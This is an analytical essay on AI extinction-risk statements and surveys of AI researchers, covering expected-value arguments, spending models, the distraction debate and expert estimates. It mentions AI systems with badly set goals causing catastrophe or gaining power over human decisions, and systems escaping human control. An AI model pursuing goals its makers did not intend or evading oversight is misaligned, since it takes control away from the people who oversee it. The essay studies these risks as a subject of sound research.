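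Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 10% risk over a few decades would "obviously" make the issue a top priority for society, and that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy. They still disagree strongly with the 2023 statement because they don't trust the probabilities, though they praise it for being blunt instead of relying on numbers.

### Very small probabilities

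People who multiply probabilities by losses can reach ridiculous conclusions. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises to use magic to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do this. Since 1,000 quadrillion divided by 10 quadrillion is 100, the expected return is 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

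If that reasoning is absurd, perhaps it's also absurd to give priority to extinction from AI just because the loss would be so large. But 5% isn't a tiny probability. It is 500 trillion times Pascal's figure, and people take precautions against much less likely events every day. US agencies ask what citizens will pay to reduce their risk of death by amounts such as 1 in 10,000, and use the answers to evaluate safety rules.

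In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour gives a version that is harder to dismiss. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague will wipe out humanity unless he buys the stranger a pint, because the brewery also makes vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the story about the pint a one in a million chance, for a combined chance of one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion future people might exist if humanity survives, so buying the pint saves an expected ten lives.

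The probability of a catastrophe can be very different from the probability that a particular act will prevent it. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% might think her own work has a one in a billion chance of preventing it, and might reasonably refuse to organise her life around that chance. But the statement is about a global priority, so the relevant probability is the chance that a large, coordinated effort would succeed. If such an effort cut the risk from 5% to 4.5%, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of preventing extinction and would save an expected 40 million lives.

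Counting only people alive today also stops the mugger from raising the reward until it outweighs any doubt. The reward can't exceed eight billion lives, so a one in a quadrillion chance of saving everyone is worth eight millionths of a life, which is too little to justify meeting the mugger's demand.

Price argues that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. He admits that a low enough bar would lead to Pascal's mugging, in which even an implausible threat has to be taken seriously because it is so large. He thinks the answer is to consider the expertise of the people raising the alarm.

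A risk can be worth taking seriously without being a global priority. A 1 in 10 million chance of losing eight billion people gives 800 expected deaths. That risk might justify paying some specialists to investigate, but not an effort on the scale of preventing nuclear war. The median respondent's estimate of 5% supports the statement much better than Price's principle would on its own.

### Whether effort now would help

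A large risk is no reason to spend money if nobody can reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, shows this with an economic model that also counts only present lives. If *s* is the share of national income that society should spend on reducing the risk, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × probability of extinction × value of remaining life.

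Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. In a cautious example, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 times a person's yearly consumption. Multiplying these gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income on the problem every year. If the effectiveness were zero, the right amount to spend would be zero, however high the risk.

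Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. An extinction estimate alone therefore isn't enough to set a budget. The 33% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that real efforts would be a waste.

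Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth at least $646 billion after a heavy discount for the delay.

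The 0.1 points are Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that match what we know about ours, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Most of the money is for pandemics, and they suggest AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion. By their valuation, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. If the survey's 5% is all extinction and the risk stays constant for a century, the risk per decade is about 0.5%, so the work would have to remove only about a three-hundredth of that risk.

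That sounds achievable, but a sceptic can deny that anyone knows how to do even this much. If runaway AI requires a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, researchers might spend years securing the wrong kind of system. Dan Hendrycks argued in the Center for AI Safety's press release that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place", since the public hadn't been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19 either. The comparison is imperfect because health officials had earlier pandemics to learn from. Still, some of the work Shulman and Thornley recommend, such as finding out how neural networks reach their outputs, can start with existing systems and would be useful even if the risk turned out to be small.

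Other measures might do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they leave the argument for this to a later essay. Slowing AI could also delay treatments that save lives. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares never building superintelligence with building it at once, assuming that success would raise the average remaining lifetime from 40 years to 1,400. Building it would then lengthen the lives of people alive today, on average, unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be about 33%.

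A researcher who believes either version of this could put the probability of extinction at 5% and oppose a permanent ban. She could also sign the 2023 statement, which contains no call to stop AI development. Bostrom finds that a delay is often worthwhile when the initial risk is high and safety work steadily reduces it. The possible benefits of AI are therefore a reason to oppose some ways of reducing the risk, but hardly a reason not to reduce it.

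### Attention drawn from present harms

Critics of the extinction statements often say these statements distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She wrote after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Her complaint doesn't depend on the probability of extinction, because she thinks the warnings help the companies whatever their leaders believe.

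*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the objection. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, allows technology executives to dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. They argue that these effects draw attention away from harms such as misinformation, biased decisions and lost privacy.

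Swoboda and colleagues doubt several of these steps. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in the year after ChatGPT's release, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the new fears. They add that investment could pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the 2023 statement, but so did many academics and others who had no stake in the companies. One of the authors, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, and so has an interest in the answer. Their point about ChatGPT is still good, because two things that rise together may have the same cause.

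The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, even after seeing headlines about catastrophe.

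This is strong evidence that members of the public can worry about more than one kind of harm, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or about companies that would rather discuss a future disaster than a current lawsuit. Lennard is mostly concerned with powerful people, and an experiment with headlines can't show how they set their agendas.

The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it was "crucial" to address the harms people already experience. Price likewise sees no reason to choose between present harms and extinction risk, because good regulation has to cover both, though he accepts that time and money are limited. The money for reducing extinction risk needn't come from work on present harms. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI over a decade is less than half of what investors put into generative AI in that year. Regulators' attention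 may be harder to divide, and a researcher who thinks it is already too scarce has a reason not to sign the statement, even if she puts the probability of extinction at 5%.

### Consistency without agreement

A researcher who accepts the argument's premises can consistently answer 5% in the survey and sign the statement, even if the premises are false or most researchers don't believe them. A respondent who rejects any premise could give the same estimate and refuse to sign.

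The fewest respondents probably accept the premise about effort. Grace and colleagues found that most respondents thought getting AI to do what people actually want was an important problem, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

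## What researchers say when asked about priority, pace and worry

A researcher's estimate of extinction risk is only indirect evidence of whether they would accept a risk statement, because signers mostly make claims about what people should do. Survey teams have also asked researchers about priorities, the speed of AI progress and their worries. These questions are closer to the statements than questions about probability are, though the wording never matches exactly.

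### The priority of safety research

In the survey question closest to the 2023 statement on extinction, Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 of their respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and 70% wanted it prioritised more. The share was 49% in 2016, among 167 people, and 68% in 2022, among 263. With samples of this size, chance could easily explain the two-point rise since 2022 but could hardly explain the 21-point rise since 2016.

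People who answered this question and people who signed the statement were both judging what society should do, without giving a probability, so the two match well in that respect. But the question covers far more than extinction, because Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any AI-related work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making the systems more capable. Work to stop a hiring program from rejecting women or a driverless car from hitting cyclists would count. A researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction could therefore still ask for much more safety research to prevent harms like these.

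All respondents saw some examples of safety research, and half of those in 2023 saw an extra one about bias in AI. Their answers did not differ from those of the other half. If most people had taken "safety" to mean preventing extinction, an everyday example should have persuaded some sceptics, so respondents had probably already understood the term broadly.

Answers to the question are also relative to how much attention safety research gets at the time. Someone who believes that society gives it almost no attention could want to double that amount and still rank safety research far below pandemics. Safety research probably received more attention in 2023 than in 2016, so a researcher who answered "more" both times may have wanted a good deal more attention for it in 2023 than in 2016.

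The share of researchers who would accept the 2023 statement could be higher or lower than 70%. Some people who want more safety research would reject the word "extinction", while others might think the risk of extinction deserves priority but prefer to reduce it through regulation.

Grace and colleagues also asked about a narrower danger that many signatories have in mind, the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Just over half (54%) thought the problem was very important (41%) or one of the most important in the field (13%), and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI.

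The 70% result can be consistent with respondents' reluctance to call the problem more valuable to work on today than others, because the two questions use different comparisons. Suppose a researcher thinks 2% of AI research is about safety and 6% should be. She wants society to triple the share, but she still wants 94% of the work to be about something else, and she may see no reason to move her own students from medical imaging to alignment. She may also think that useful alignment work has to wait for more advanced systems.

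She could still sign the 2023 statement, since it gives no timeline. But her answers would give little support to anyone citing it as evidence that researchers want alignment work to come first. On Russell's question, respondents' views of the problem's importance are fairly close to what signers assert, but respondents are noticeably less enthusiastic about working on it now.

Many respondents also thought other people's fears were poorly informed. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and another 44% "to a large extent", while only 17% thought misunderstandings played little or no part.

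Questions were assigned at random, so the people who answered this one should resemble those who answered the question about safety research. If 70% of respondents want more safety research and 55% attribute people's concerns mostly to misunderstandings, at least a quarter must hold both views. A researcher who holds both might approve of the work the 2023 statement would encourage but still refuse to sign it for fear of adding to the confusion.

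### Eleven scenarios, from fake news to lost meaning

Grace and colleagues described eleven scenarios to 1,345 of the 2023 respondents and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The scenarios included both the dangers signers worry about and other problems AI might cause. The table keeps the paper's order, from the scenario that drew the most extreme concern to the one that drew the least.

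| Scenario | Share choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse | Between 30% and 71% |
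| A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Between 30% and 71% |
| People spend less time with other people and more with AI | Between 30% and 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | Between 30% and 71% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions | Between 30% and 71% |
| Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | Between 30% and 71% |

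The list doesn't include extinction by name. The closest scenario, a catastrophe caused by badly set goals, ranks seventh. The scenario closest to severe disempowerment ranks tenth, but it is milder, because people could lose part of their role in decisions without losing it permanently. Respondents were more worried about engineered viruses, which the 2023 statement also covers if "extinction from AI" includes harm people might cause with AI.

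A signer could agree with this whole ranking. The statement compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with false information, so someone can rank false information first among AI's problems and still want a global effort to prevent extinction. But if someone cites the statement to show that AI researchers worry most about extinction, the ranking is evidence against them.

It also doesn't separate likelihood from severity. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible. False information was already spreading in 2023, so respondents could be nearly certain of it. A respondent who thought an AI catastrophe had a one in twenty chance might reasonably be less concerned about it than about false information, or more, depending on how she weighs a small chance of an enormous loss.

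In June 2026, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 international experts that combined the likelihood and severity of risks. In a Delphi study, panel members answer the same questions more than once and see how the others answered in between. According to MIT Sloan, the experts' assessments put catastrophic risks from AI "far above standard tolerability thresholds", which are the highest probabilities people are prepared to accept for harm of a given size.

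This finding matches the 2023 statement more closely than a list of concerns does, because a risk above the threshold is one that somebody ought to reduce. But the thresholds for mass death are very low. Price suggested the standard of commercial aviation as a crude limit, and by that standard even a researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would find it intolerable. The finding, like the statement, therefore fits a wide range of estimates. The catastrophes in the study also include hacking, bioweapons and autonomous weapons, many of which could be terrible without threatening humanity's survival.

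A Delphi study is also a poor way to measure disagreement. Panel members who see the group's answers tend to move towards them, so their final answers may be closer together than if each had answered alone. And organisers choose members for their expertise, so a panel of 272 experts can't represent the thousands of authors AI Impacts wrote to.

### How fast AI should advance

Signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted a pause. Seven months later, Grace and colleagues asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future":

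- Much slower: 5%
- Somewhat slower: 30%
- Current speed: 27%
- Somewhat faster: 23%
- Much faster: 16%

Among respondents, 35% preferred slower progress, 39% preferred faster progress, and the others preferred the current speed. Either side could claim a majority by including those who preferred the current speed, since 62% wanted progress to be no faster than it was and 66% wanted it to be no slower.

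A supporter of the pause letter could reasonably have picked either "much slower" or "somewhat slower". The letter called for a complete stop to training the most powerful systems, but the stop was to last at least six months, a tenth of the five years in the question, and it left most AI research alone. The share who would have supported the letter's main request might therefore be anywhere from 5% to 35%, or higher if some who were happy with the current speed wanted a short break to write safety rules.

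The match is looser than that because respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. In practice, a company that slows down may fall behind, which is why the letter's signers asked for a pause that outsiders could verify. A researcher who would like everyone to slow down might still oppose a pause because he or she expects some laboratories to ignore it, while one who likes fast progress in principle might support a pause because he or she considers the actual race reckless.

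Preferring slower progress is also not the same as supporting a government ban. Signatories of the October 2025 statement wanted a prohibition on superintelligence, and none of the five options comes close to that. O'Donovan and colleagues recount the closest result, from a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. When the members had to choose, 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

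Thinking AGI is the wrong goal is very different from supporting a prohibition. A researcher may think so because pursuing AGI wastes money, or because current methods won't achieve it. In the same survey, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. People who believe this could easily consider a ban pointless, though fewer may believe it now because AI has advanced so quickly since the survey.

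*Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July 2026, calls for tools to slow AI progress later. The 2023 survey had no question about such tools, and a respondent who wanted much faster progress could still have supported the request. The survey did cover something fairly close to the statement's main premise, that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.

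In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly right. The survey also covered how likely progress was to accelerate dramatically after high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 20% for within two years and 80% for within thirty years.

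Most respondents (61%) also thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. So the fear behind the 2026 statement was already common among researchers three years earlier, when presumably far fewer of them were thinking about automated AI research.

Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 interviewees about this directly. In the newsletter The Attack Surface, Field reports that 20 of them ranked the automation of AI research and development among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field says this is because AI's capabilities could improve much faster than people's ability to oversee, steer or govern it. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* make almost exactly the same claim.

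The interviewees ranked a danger, and a ranking is closer to a claim about priority than a probability estimate is. But 25 people are too few to represent AI researchers as a whole, and Field and his colleagues did not choose them at random. An interviewee can also rank this risk near the top while thinking that every risk from AI is small. The reasons people gave are therefore more useful than the count of 20 out of 25.

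Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten researchers rejected the idea of developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% accepted it. The figures appear to come from the University College London survey that O'Donovan's team ran in 2024. People who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. These answers are broadly consistent with the 2023 results, because "as quickly as possible" is an extreme position and a researcher can reject it while being content with the current speed.

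More than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI (the most advanced systems) in the survey that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026, but this figure is not directly comparable with the 35% who chose slower progress in 2023. The 2023 question covered all AI progress, offered no option to stop, and asked what pace would make people optimistic rather than what pace they favoured. Someone who wants medical AI to advance quickly and frontier laboratories to slow down could be among the 39% who chose faster progress in 2023 and also in the majority in the later survey.

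Researchers' opinions may well have changed after three years in which AI advanced faster than most of them had expected. But comparing the two shares can't show by how much unless the two teams asked similar people and offered similar options. For now, the 2026 result is evidence that a call to slow frontier AI has substantial support among researchers, but only weak evidence of how much that support has grown.

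### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety compared AI with nuclear war, and the 2022 survey of computational linguists used a similar comparison. In the survey, 36% of participants found it plausible that a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war could result this century from "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems". The participants made up about 5% of the 6,323 people in the target population.

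This wording overlaps with the 2023 statement more than any of the questions about priority do, but the overlap is misleading. The linguists judged how bad a catastrophe might be, whereas the signers judged how much effort should go into preventing one. An all-out nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so a linguist could agree with the sentence and still think extinction impossible. The linguists' question also excludes a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, because the terrorist makes the decisions himself, but the signers may have had that danger in mind.

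The 2023 survey gives a rough idea of what the linguists may have meant by "plausible". When asked about the next 100 years, 41% of its respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If the linguists had held the same views, the 36% who agreed would have had estimates somewhat above 10%, and many of those who disagreed would have put the chance at 2% or 5%.

The real cut-off could differ, because the linguists were considering a less extreme catastrophe, which should have been easier to accept. But the calculation shows how a majority rejecting the word "plausible" can be consistent with a median of 5%.

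A linguist could reasonably have disagreed with the 2022 sentence and then signed the 2023 statement. She might fear misuse, have changed her mind after seeing ChatGPT, or believe that even an implausible extinction deserves a global effort. But if she read "alongside" in the 2023 statement as "about as large as", she would have trouble reconciling the two answers. On that stronger reading, the 2022 result is the best survey evidence that many researchers would have refused to sign.

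### What researchers write when nobody mentions extinction

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. The surveys covered so far had all asked researchers to respond to ideas supplied by someone else.

The survey team received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories. Only 3.4%, or about 126 answers, were categorized as existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%), so no subject dominated. A further 5.1% worried most about hype, and 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

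Karanam, the survey's main coder, spent a summer reading the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she concludes from them that researchers mostly are not. She adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. That category contains 4.0% of answers. Another 2.0% were about superintelligent or sentient AI, 1.6% about unspecified safety problems and 1.0% about people losing agency or meaning through automation.

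Some answers fell into more than one category, so the shares for all the categories add up to about 137%. Existential risk and these four related categories therefore account for at most 12% of answers, and that includes every answer close to the subject of the 2023 statement.

A few more respondents who worry about extinction may be among those who wrote about misuse. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and Karanam notes that few gave details. A person who wrote that AI might fall into "the wrong hands" could have been thinking of a fraudster or of someone building a biological weapon. But one of the longer answers in this group dismisses the danger of a superintelligent AI going rogue, so it would be a mistake to count many of these answers as unstated worries about extinction.

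In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Another survey, by Bao and colleagues and cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

### Why 5% and silence can go together

The median researcher in one survey gives extinction or something like it a 5% chance, but hardly anyone mentions it in another survey, which asks an open question about one worry. The simplest explanation is that people answer such a question with whatever comes to mind first. A specialist in computer vision might put the chance of extinction at 5%, think it almost certain that fake videos will disrupt elections, and see her own students struggling to find jobs. Asked for one worry, she writes "fake videos". Her answer doesn't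 reveal whether extinction is second on her list or tenth.

If this explanation is right, other worries should also shrink when nobody suggests them. They do, by similar factors:

| Worry | When respondents saw it described (2023) | When they had to name it themselves (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% saw substantial or extreme concern | 8.8% |
| Manipulation of opinion or people | 79% saw substantial or extreme concern | 1.9% |
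| Economic inequality | 71% saw substantial or extreme concern | 3.8% |
| Extinction or a similar outcome | 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance | 3.4% |

The share for inequality falls by a factor of about 19 and the share for extinction by about 17. The last column doesn't mean that 96% of researchers don't care about inequality, and its figure for extinction calls for the same caution. The comparison is rough because the two teams surveyed different people and a 5% estimate is not the same as substantial concern.

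The London survey also provides evidence, because the same people answered both kinds of question. When O'Donovan's team gave them a list of AI's possible negative effects, cybercrime was among the three they selected most often, along with disinformation and the use of data without consent. In the free-text box, only 0.9% wrote about fraud and 1.2% about security. Some of those who mentioned malicious use may have meant cybercrime, but few of the researchers who selected cybercrime from the list can have considered it their greatest worry.

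The free-text answers may be roughly what one would expect from the 2023 survey. In that survey, about one respondent in twenty put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances at 70% or more. If only people that alarmed thought of this risk first, around 5% would name it, which is not far from the 3.4% who did.

A critic could object that this is too generous to researchers. Someone who truly believes there is a 5% chance of losing eight billion lives should find it hard to worry more about fake videos, since the expected deaths would put extinction near the top of almost any list. That so few people mention it suggests that many respondents who enter 5% don't hold the belief in a way that affects their everyday thinking about AI.

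This argument has some merit, because many people probably came up with the number on the spot and could not have been worrying about a probability they had not yet considered. But worry is a poor guide to expected loss in other areas of life too. Most people accept that a nuclear war is possible and would be far worse than losing their job, yet many more of them worry about the job. They can still want governments to keep working on arms control.

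A risk statement is a kind of prompt, since the organiser supplies the idea and the signer approves it. Prompted survey answers are therefore the better guide to how many researchers might sign one if asked. Unprompted answers are more useful for judging whether researchers think about extinction without being asked, and they are strong evidence against the claim that the signatories were voicing the field's main worry.

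### Two teams criticise each other

O'Donovan's team and AI Impacts each think the other's survey is badly designed. O'Donovan's team thinks that probability questions mask uncertainty and diversity. It also objects that AI Impacts treated respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future and left them no room to think about risk in other terms.

The last objection is fair if it applies only to the extinction questions. A researcher who thinks the real danger of AI is the concentration of power can only answer them with a low probability, which doesn't tell readers what she fears. But the objection doesn't hold for the whole survey, because 1,345 respondents rated eleven scenarios and could add one of their own, and 115 did. The published answers to the probability questions also clearly show how much opinions varied.

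Like a median, an open question about one worry hides information, because a researcher with six serious concerns names only one. O'Donovan and colleagues also overstate the result when they write that only 3% of researchers "prioritise existential risks". The respondents said what worried them most, and a person can want a risk to have priority without worrying about it most.

AI Impacts' criticisms of the London team's sampling include the 4% response rate, the lack of any reported effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, an unclear method of choosing whom to invite, and the exclusion of 20% of completed questionnaires.

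For their 2026 article, O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers that researchers had posted on a public archive between January 2020 and February 2024 under four AI-related headings. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team chose at random which of them to invite to a survey. Of the 5,318 people who finished the questionnaire, the team kept only those who had ticked a consent box. Research ethics ordinarily requires dropping the others, and doing so would bias the result only if people who overlooked the box had different worries.

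The choice of archive produced a broader group of respondents than AI Impacts surveyed. It included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it as a tool, and 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. This breadth doesn't explain the low figure for existential risk, because even if everyone who named that risk belonged to the 75%, they would make up only about 4.5% of that group.

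The response rate is the more serious weakness. Only 3.7% of the people invited answered the open question, and the team offered no payment. The London survey alone is therefore not enough to show that its respondents are typical. AI Impacts had a higher response rate and at least checked who had not responded.

Still, nonresponse would have to be very lopsided to change the main finding. The true share naming existential risk would be 10% only if people with that worry were about a third as likely to answer as everyone else. That seems unlikely, because the survey was about attitudes to AI and people with strong fears usually want others to hear them. In Katja Grace's experience, people who work on AI safety were unusually keen to take part in her own survey.

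AI Impacts is probably right that its sample is better, and O'Donovan's team is right that a probability doesn't reveal what researchers care about most. Neither criticism explains much of the gap between 5% and 3%, which are answers to different questions. A team could test this explanation by giving the same researchers the empty box first, then a list of worries, then a request for a probability. If most of those who entered 5% left extinction out of the box but rated it a substantial concern on the list, the form of the question would explain most of the gap. If they rated it a minor concern even on the list, the critics who doubt that people mean the probabilities they enter would have a much stronger case.

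## Whose beliefs the statements and the surveys count

AI Impacts and O'Donovan's team both surveyed people who write research papers about AI. The signatories of the risk statements also include company executives, full-time safety researchers and people from outside the field. A headline can describe any of these people as "experts", but the typical estimate of the chance of a catastrophe varies by expert group, from well under 1% in one to 25% or more in others.

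### Four kinds of expertise

Nobody has seen AI cause human extinction, so nobody is an expert on it the way a cardiologist is an expert on heart attacks. But several groups have relevant knowledge.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at AI conferences. They build and test AI systems, so they should be good judges of how current methods work and where they fail. But most specialise in a narrow area such as image recognition, and extinction would also depend on politics, biology and the behaviour of companies. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of these non-technical factors.

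AI safety specialists study how advanced systems could escape human control and how to prevent it. They know the arguments about extinction best, including the objections. However, few people who think the danger is imaginary choose this career, and the specialists work among colleagues who also chose it.

Employees of frontier companies see unreleased models and internal test results, and they know how carefully their employers act on those results. Outsiders may learn these things months later or never. But employees' salaries and shares give them a reason to understate the danger, or to exaggerate it if a frightening technology also sounds valuable.

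Trained forecasters know how to put numbers on uncertain events. The best known are superforecasters, who have excellent records on near-term political and economic questions. Hadshar, who wrote about the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts with its organisers, notes that there is little evidence that this skill extends to technical subjects such as AI or to forecasts many decades ahead.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, thinks AI researchers get too much credit as authorities on its dangers. He compares them to software developers, who aren't necessarily experts on cybersecurity. His point about specialisation is reasonable, but cybersecurity experts learn from thousands of real attacks, while AI safety specialists have no past extinctions to learn from. Safety specialists do run experiments that other people can check, so polling them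 isn't like polling astrologers about whether astrology works. But those experiments involve existing systems, and using them to draw conclusions about extinction still takes judgement.

Past accuracy doesn't settle whom to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. That is a reason to doubt superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk if the danger comes from rapid progress. But a forecaster who was wrong about how soon AI would pass a mathematics test could still be right that people will stay in control of it.

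### Estimates from each group

The table below compares estimates from the 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey of AI authors with four others. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed safety researchers in 2021, and another survey of a similar community was published soon afterwards. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed its attendees. The newest figures, from May and June 2026, come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the answers of a standing panel of experts.

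| Group | People | Outcome and deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | 29 | Same | 3% |
| Conference authors, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances, no deadline | 5% |
| Safety and strategy researchers, results in 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, no deadline | 10% |
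| Safety researchers (Bensinger), 2021 | 44 | Future drastically less valuable because AI doesn't do what its users intended, no deadline | 30% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | A panel of 277 in late 2025 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

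The medians differ a great deal, but no two surveys in the table asked about the same outcome. Bensinger's question was the broadest. A respondent could count a future as having "drastically less" value if people survived and stayed in charge but lost most of what the future could have offered, so his 30% is not an extinction estimate.

The summit question didn't mention AI. One attendee assigned most of the probability to events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed, and another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The expert panel, by contrast, considered an event that could kill 800 million people and leave more than seven billion alive. Anyone who thinks AI could cause extinction through mass death should consider this event at least as likely as extinction.

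Even so, the wording can't explain all the differences. The superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament answered the same question, and the experts' median was eight times as high. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 29 experts, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two medians barely overlap. Grace and colleagues report intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI experts.

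Part of the disagreement is about when powerful AI will exist. After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. In this smaller group, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the gap must have another cause, such as different views of what the machines would do or how well people would respond.

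The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they rewarded participants who correctly predicted what other participants would say. Hadshar reports that the participants who did this best tended to give lower estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Predicting what one's peers will say is also a different skill from predicting the future. Superforecasters, who scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

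Superforecasters gave the lowest estimates in the table (0.38% for extinction), but they evidently still considered AI a priority. When the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce various extinction risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. When asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, superforecasters put AI first before the tournament and second, behind nuclear weapons, afterwards.

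### Differences within the safety community

Safety specialists disagree among themselves, so any summary of their views depends on whom it counts. Bensinger sent his two-question survey to about 117 people, and 44 replied. The median answer was 70% among those who said they worked at MIRI and 26% among those who said they worked at OpenAI.

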